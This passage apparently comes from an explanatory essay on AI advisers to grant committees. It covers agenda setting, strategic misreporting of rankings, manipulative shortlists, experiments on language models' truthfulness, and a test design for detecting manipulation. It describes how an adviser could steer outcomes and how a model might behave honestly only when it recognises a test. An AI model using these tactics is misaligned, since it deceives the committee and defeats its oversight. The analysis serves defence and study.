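The foundation's three-member panel from the beginning shows how well this can work. Its members rank the proposals A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Suppose the adviser prefers A, B, C and sets the voting order. It first puts B against C, and B wins. It then puts A against B, and A wins. The result is the adviser's own ranking, and the members never vote on A against C, which C would have won.

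Curello and Sinander prove that this strategy is regret-free. Whatever the votes are, no other order could have produced a ranking that keeps every pair already ranked as the chair prefers and adds another such pair. The guarantee covers the whole ranking, so a chair that cares only about first place can still find that it would have done better by knowing the votes. Suppose it prefers A, B, C, D. Majorities prefer A to C and D, B to A and C, C to D, and D to B. Insertion sort produces B, A, C, D. If the chair had known the votes, it could have put D against B and then A against D, which would place A above B without a direct vote. A would then finish first, since it also beats C.

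When the winner of each vote faces the next option in the adviser's order, an adviser that can't predict the votes does best to report its true ranking in reverse. Its favourite then comes last and has to win only one vote. A foundation could remove this reason to misreport by starting from the bottom of the reported ranking, but that would give the adviser's favourite the best position.

All of this assumes that members vote honestly on each pair, which Curello and Sinander call the main limitation of their analysis. Members who look ahead can reverse the result. On the three-member panel, a first-round win for B leads to a final that A wins, so the member who ranks the proposals B, C, A does better by voting for C in the first round.

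| First vote | Final opponent | Winner if members vote honestly | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

The adviser can exploit the voting order without knowing the members' preferences, but it must know whether they vote honestly or look ahead to later votes. If it expects honest votes and the members look ahead, the order meant to elect A elects C instead.

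The voting order makes no difference to honest voters unless their majorities form a cycle. Cycles are common enough on small committees to matter. Curello and Sinander put the probability of a cycle at 39% for five voters and five options, and at 61% for seven voters and six options. They also cite a survey of 127 real elections, which found cycles in 29% overall and in 59% of the 32 with 25 voters or fewer.

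A committee can protect itself by drawing the voting order by lot. On the three-member panel, each proposal then wins a third of the time, whether or not members look ahead. The committee could also vote on every pair. That takes 10 votes for five options and 45 for ten, but it reveals any cycle, and the members can then discuss what to do about it.

### Shortlists

Shortlisting can give an adviser more power than a ballot or a tie-breaking vote. In the panel at the start of this section, three members rank the proposals B, A, C and one ranks them A, B, C. If they vote only on the adviser's top two and the adviser honestly reports A, B, C, the panel chooses between A and B, and B wins by three votes to one. If the adviser instead reports A, C, B, the choice is between A and C, and A wins unanimously.

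The same misreport that produced only a tie under the Borda count now elects A for certain, and the minutes would show every member agreeing with the adviser's first choice. This works without a cycle, since B would beat both other proposals. The adviser only has to leave out the strongest rival to its favourite, and doesn't have to predict the members' ballots exactly.

A shortlist from a system with different preferences can still be useful, because people make mistakes. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, model an algorithm that narrows a set of options and a person who picks from what remains. The person's judgment is noisy, meaning the person sometimes ranks the options in the wrong order. They call the algorithm misaligned if its true ranking differs from the person's.

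In one example, a map service offers a driver two of three routes. The driver's true ranking is 1, 2, 3, but when she chooses alone, she confuses the first two 10% of the time and picks route 2. A service that shared her ranking would offer routes 1 and 2, so she would make the same mistake just as often. If the service instead ranks the routes 1, 3, 2 and offers routes 1 and 3, she always picks route 1. The misaligned service helps more because it removes the option she tends to confuse with the best one.

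This works only if the best option stays on the list. If the service drops route 1 in a fraction *e* of cases and otherwise offers routes 1 and 3, the driver gets the best route with probability 1 − *e*, so she benefits only if *e* is below 10%.

A committee has less to gain from a shortlist, because voting already corrects some of its members' mistakes. Three independent members who are each as reliable as the driver have a 97.2% chance of a correct majority, so a shortlist helps them only if it omits the best option in fewer than 2.8% of cases. When the second-best option is almost as good as the best, even a perfect shortlist adds little, and one that leaves only bad options does much more harm.

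Song and colleagues also ask when one algorithm can help every user in a group whose members want different things. Maximising the group's total benefit never requires randomness, but helping every member sometimes does. Suppose three departments each choose one of ten software packages for their own use. Each has a different best package but can only guess which it is, so it has a 10% chance of choosing correctly. An adviser that always lists the same two packages leaves out at least one department's best. If it instead draws two of the three best packages at random for each list, each department's best appears two-thirds of the time. When it appears, the department picks it half the time, so its overall chance of choosing correctly is 1/3. This solution suits separate choices better than a committee's single decision, where members share one result.

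The algorithm in this model follows its own ranking and doesn't plan for how the person will respond. A manipulating adviser would plan for the response, so if it gained from the driver taking route 2, it would offer routes 2 and 3 and leave out the driver's true favourite. Whether a misaligned shortlist helps therefore depends less on how far the two rankings differ than on whether the system has a reason to remove the best option.

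A committee can limit the damage by letting any member restore an option to the list. One member who knew about B could then undo the misreport in the example above. But members can restore only options they have read about, and a shortlist is usually meant to save them that reading.

The alternative is to send some of the excluded options to the panel and see how they do. In the "la Caixa" round, about 5% of the applications that reached specialists won funding. If the flagged applications were as good as the rest, and the foundation had also sent specialists a random 19 of the 76 it had rejected beforehand, without mentioning the flags, it should have expected about one award. There would still have been a 35% chance of no awards, so a single year's sample of that size could not show whether the flagged applications were worse. If it had sent all 76, that chance would have been below 2%.

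## Whether AI systems misreport rankings in practice

A misreport that would benefit an AI adviser endangers a committee only if the adviser can find it and would submit it. Experiments published in 2026 on language models give partial evidence on both points. In the most relevant experiments, researchers assigned the model a goal or a ranking, so the results show how models serve an aim they are given and much less about aims they might have acquired in training.

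### Checking every ballot a model could cast

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (June 2026) describes the most direct test. A model votes alongside four others, and its prompt gives it a ranking to treat as its own, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program called an oracle then tries every ballot the model could have cast. With five options there are only 120 rankings, so the oracle can list every misreport that would elect an option the model prefers and identify those with the best available result.

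The design has 600 elections under five voting rules, and in exactly half of them, some misreport would benefit the voter. Four models answering four versions of the prompt would produce 9,600 ballots. But the paper contains no ballots from language models, so it doesn't show how often they find a beneficial misreport or which rules they exploit most easily. It does give results for a voter that picks a valid ballot at random. The table covers the 300 elections in which a misreport can benefit the voter. Copeland's rule elects the option with the best record in head-to-head votes.

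| Voting rule | Random ballot improves the result | Random ballot gets the best result available |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26.9% | 26.1% |
| Borda count | 12.8% | 12.1% |
| Approval | 18.7% | 17.9% |
| Instant runoff | 29.9% | 28.9% |
| Copeland | 21.7% | 18.7% |
| All five | 22.0% | 20.8% |

A model that misunderstood the rules and scrambled its ballot would therefore appear to manipulate successfully in more than a fifth of these elections. The other 300 elections help identify such a model, because no misreport can benefit the voter. The random voter still departs from its honest ballot in 93% of them, whereas a competent manipulator would have no reason to.

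This check can overcount attempted manipulations because it includes every ballot that differs from the honest one. Under plurality, only first place matters, so a model that put its favourite first and jumbled the rest would be counted even though its ballot had the same effect as an honest one.

The random rates also don't predict which rules would be easiest for a learning system to manipulate. The benchmark paper cites work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information about the other ballots. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate and instant runoff was comparatively hard, the reverse of what a reader might infer from the table.

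None of the four prompts leaves the model to decide whether to be honest. The "sincere" prompt tells it to vote according to its true preferences, and the "civic" prompt says that honest voting is important. The "strategic" and "expert" prompts tell it to get the best winner it can. A misreport under the strategic prompt would show obedience and skill, but under the sincere prompt it would show that the model had ignored its instructions or made a mistake.

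### Advisers with a stated bias

The same five researchers did test language models in a companion study. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) used Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk problem, in which an adviser has a known bias towards larger amounts. The study covered eight models in 39,569 calls, with biases from 0 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models reported amounts rather than rankings.

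If the largest possible grant is 100,000 euros, a bias of 0.12 means that the adviser wants the award to be 12,000 euros more than the right amount. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser would reveal only whether the right amount is above or below 26,000 euros. The models instead usually gave a single number, equal to the right amount plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff produced almost the same results as telling them that accurate and honest communication was important.

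How much the adviser gains from this exaggeration depends on how the reader interprets the number. A panel that takes it at face value makes exactly the award the adviser wants. Hasani Balyani and colleagues instead used a statistical program that had learned from the model's other messages how the model's numbers related to the right amounts. The program could therefore subtract the bias, and the adviser gained nothing by exaggerating. A panel could make the same correction if it knew the bias or had seen the right answer in earlier cases, but a foundation rarely learns what size of grant would have been right.

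Being vague with this program would have been even worse for the adviser. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser's expected loss is 0.12², or about 0.014, if the program can work out the right amount. If the adviser reveals only whether the amount is above or below 0.26, its expected loss rises to about 0.050. As the researchers acknowledge, the models' openness therefore isn't good evidence that they would stay open when being vague would reduce their loss.

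It is also unclear whether the models' numbers were lies. Most messages contained only a number, which could be a claim about the right amount or a request for a particular award. A committee that wants to detect misreports should say explicitly which one it wants.

In another condition, the prompt told the model how many ranges the most informative equilibrium has. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then often stated a correct range. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four other models, including GPT-4o, almost never did. Without the hint, no reasoning model adopted the equilibrium.

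This doesn't prove that the reasoning models calculated the ranges, since the solution is standard and probably appears in their training data. The researchers also tried a hint that contained two more ranges than any equilibrium allows. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly corrected it, stating a range from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages.

The study also shows how easily an evaluation can misjudge a model. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the correct division into seven ranges in 80% of its messages, but the original software detected only two ranges because it treated the 7 in "Interval 7" as an amount on the same scale as 0.51. The researchers found the mistake by checking the messages directly, without a statistical model. Rankings are easier to check this way, and anyone testing an adviser should keep the original reports so that others can do so.

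### Rankings submitted to a mechanism

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had language models submit rankings to several matching mechanisms and counted how many of the rankings were truthful. Each market had five applicants and five places, such as jobs or school seats. Each model acted for one applicant, and its prompt gave that applicant's true ranking and everyone else's preferences. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran 100 markets for every combination of model, mechanism, setting and set of preferences.

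Honest applicants can be safe under one mechanism but worse off under another, as in this example. Applicants P and Q both want company X most, and R wants company Y most. P's second choice is Y. X prefers Q to P, and Y prefers P to R.

Under the Boston mechanism, companies first consider the applicants who listed them first, and every acceptance is final. X takes Q and Y takes R, so P ends up with the remaining company, Z. P would have got Y by falsely listing it first. Under deferred acceptance, companies accept applicants only provisionally. After X rejects P, P applies to Y, which drops R for P. P gets Y with an honest list and can't do better with a false one.

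Deferred acceptance, random serial dictatorship and top trading cycles are all strategyproof for the applicants. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order. In top trading cycles, they in effect swap their priorities at different places. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance modifies deferred acceptance to give applicants better matches overall, but lets them gain from some misreports. The table compares the models' truthfulness with that of people in earlier experiments, as Hoshino and colleagues report it.

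| Mechanism | Can an applicant gain by misreporting? | Truthful language models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99% to 100% | 40% to 60% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | Sometimes | 87% | About 70% |

The figures for the two versions of deferred acceptance are averages over two sets of preferences. The researchers took both the preferences and the instructions from the human experiment. The comparison for random serial dictatorship is less exact because the instructions differed.

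People were more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted version of deferred acceptance, where lying can improve a participant's outcome, than under the standard version, where it can't. The language models were more truthful under the standard version, as the theory would predict. They also misreported far more under the Boston mechanism than under any of the others.

The models didn't always behave as the theory predicts. Under top trading cycles, Gemini could gain nothing by lying, yet it was truthful mostly between 70% and 90% of the time, less than under the efficiency-adjusted version. GPT-5.2 was usually more truthful under top trading cycles. A strategyproof rule seems to help most when it is obvious to the adviser that honesty is safe, as it is under random serial dictatorship.

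Some of the models' honesty may also come from training data that described these mechanisms. The models sometimes named the mechanism or its best strategy in their written reasoning, although the prompts had mentioned neither. A committee that invents its own strategyproof rule can't count on models being familiar with it. Other models might also behave differently, as might GPT-5.2 with its reasoning setting on, since it was tested with the setting off.

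Under the Boston mechanism, applicants whose models misreported often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, such applicants were often worse off. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one model's misreporting, because other models in the same market may also have misreported. An oracle like the one in the voting benchmark could isolate it by holding the other four lists fixed and trying every alternative for the fifth.

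Honesty is also easier to secure in matching than in a committee decision. Several strategyproof matching mechanisms exist because each applicant cares only about its own place, but no ordinary voting rule is strategyproof when a committee chooses one of three or more proposals. The frequent misreports under the Boston mechanism are therefore more relevant to a panel that uses the Borda count than the high rates of honesty in the table.

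### When the adviser chooses the rule

An adviser that combines the members' preferences into one recommendation may not need to misreport anything, because it can choose how to combine them. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on decisions for two users who had each rated five options. In one case, the ratings were as follows.

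| Option | First user | Second user | Total | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, but D is the best option for whichever user is less satisfied. When the user left the choice of method to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen chose C and Claude chose D.

Du used 1,200 cases in which these two methods disagree, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings. When the prompt didn't mention who should choose the method, the models picked an option without first asking in 93% to 98% of cases. When the user explicitly kept that choice, they picked an option in only one of 3,600 responses. Instead, they almost always explained which option each method would favour and asked the user to decide.

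When the user let the model choose, all three models always picked an option. With the film ratings, Claude chose the option with the highest total 40.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.3% and Qwen 86.0%.

Du gave the models no reason to prefer one option to another, so these differences aren't evidence of manipulation. But they show how much discretion an adviser has if the committee doesn't name a method. An adviser that favored D could say it was protecting the less satisfied user, and every rating and calculation it reported would be correct. The committee can prevent this by naming the method in advance. When Du told the models which method to use, they found the right option in all 1,500 trials.

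### Goals a model is given and goals of its own

In the cheap-talk and matching experiments, researchers wrote a preference into the prompt, and the models readily reported false rankings or inflated amounts to serve it. These results are directly relevant to a committee whose adviser works under a vendor's or an operator's instructions, such as an instruction to favour one company's products.

The two experiments neither show a model misreporting for a goal it acquired in training nor rule this out. To look for such a goal, a researcher would have to ask for an ordinary ranking without mentioning a payoff, then check whether the ranking changes when a false one would benefit, for example, the model's developer. Du's audit comes closer to ordinary use because it just asked the models for a recommendation, but the models had nothing to gain.

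### How much rankings change by chance

A model's recommendation can change even when the model has nothing to gain. Du ran 250 cases twice with identical prompts, and the chosen option changed in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Someone who saw only two runs could easily mistake this change for a response to something in the case.

Rerunning the same prompt doesn't reveal all of this instability. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, studied committees of five language models that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds before choosing among three options. On their own computer, the researchers removed all randomness, so repeated runs on the same text were identical. They then prepared 20 versions of each question with the same facts and options: the original, ten with slightly different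 wording and nine with different formatting.

Across 12 policy questions, the models' discussions diverged and the final recommendation often changed. When the models each gave one independent judgment instead, their decisions were often more stable. Discussion seems to have enlarged small differences that the wording had already produced.

Committees built from commercial models produced results that varied between runs, even with identical text and the randomness setting at zero. For one question, Shimao and colleagues measured how quickly repeated runs drifted apart. Their growth rates imply that the average gap between runs grew by the following factors between rounds 3 and 20.

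| Members of the AI committee | Growth in the gap between runs |
|---|---|
| Same model, no assigned roles | 1.5 times |
| Same model, different roles | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no assigned roles | 5.0 times |
| Different models, different roles | 2.4 times |

Giving the members a shorter memory of earlier arguments slowed the drift on all four questions where the researchers tried it. When a human committee's adviser is itself a group of models, even a well-argued recommendation may be only one of several the group would have given if the question had been worded slightly differently. The committee can check this by submitting several rewordings and seeing whether the ranking changes.

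### A test that varies the decision rule

An experimenter can use the first Borda example to check whether an adviser's ranking changes with the decision rule. In that example, B led A by 11 points to 9 on the four members' ballots, and three members put B first. The adviser's true ranking was A, B, C, D. In this test, any tie goes against A.

The adviser can then get A elected under the Borda count only by ranking A first and B last, and it can't change the result under plurality. The experimenter shows the adviser the same proposals and members' ballots many times under each rule. Each possible cause of a false ranking would produce a different pattern of rankings.

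| What shapes the ranking | Where the adviser puts B under Borda | Where it puts B under plurality |
|---|---|---|
| Honest assessment | Second | Second |
| Random variation | Varies | Varies to the same extent |
| Flattery of the members | First | First |
| Manipulation in favour of A | Last | No reason to move it |

Flattery and manipulation are easy to tell apart here because they move B in opposite directions. An honest mistake could also misplace B, but it would do so equally under both rules.

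The experimenter needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference between the rules from random variation. Two of the 24 possible rankings put A first and B last, so a model that ranked at random would produce the profitable misreport about 8% of the time under either rule. If a real adviser produced it in 5% of runs under plurality and 20% under Borda, about 75 runs with each rule would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level.

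Changing the rule also changes the wording of the prompt, and Shimao and colleagues' results show that wording alone can change a recommendation. The experimenter can measure this effect by describing one rule in two ways. For example, a Borda count that gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points always elects the same proposal as one that gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, so any difference in the adviser's rankings must come from the wording. The experimenter should also use several phrasings of each rule and repeat the test with other proposals.

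Another check is to swap B and C in the members' ballots. C then becomes A's main rival, and the adviser can elect A only by putting C last. A manipulating adviser should therefore demote C, not B. A reaction to the word "Borda" would not easily explain such a change.

The experimenter should run the test both with an instruction to get A funded and with no goal. If the model can't find the misreport even when told to pursue A, its honesty without a goal may only reflect a lack of skill. Finding the misreport when instructed but never submitting it otherwise is better evidence of honesty. Similarly, the reasoning models in the cheap-talk study could often state the equilibrium when given a hint but never adopted it on their own.

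A model could pass the test and still manipulate its rankings later. It might have recognised the experiment, or reported honestly to earn more influence over future decisions. The experimenter must also know the members' ballots and be able to calculate which false rankings would benefit the model, so the test is easier to run on invented or past decisions than during a live meeting.

### Evidence from real committees

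None of these experiments measures how people respond to a language model's ranking. Software turned the models' rankings into matches, a statistical program interpreted their cheap-talk messages, and Du only recorded the models' recommendations. People's responses could matter as much as the model's report. The clients in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment discounted biased human advice too heavily, but people might treat an AI adviser differently.

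The records from Samruk-Kazyna and the "la Caixa" Foundation can't distinguish manipulation from honest agreement or error, because neither body varied the decision rule or the AI system's stake in the result.

The experiments also leave most of the proposed remedies untested on current language models. Hoshino and colleagues applied established mechanisms to models' rankings, but those models were seeking places for themselves, not advising a committee. A foundation could test one remedy by asking a model to rank past grants without seeing their results, which the foundation already knows. Each version of the prompt would describe a different reward, such as a quadratic score or a share of the chosen project's success. If the model responds to such incentives, it should sometimes rank a predictable failure first under the quadratic score, but not when rewarded with a share of the success.
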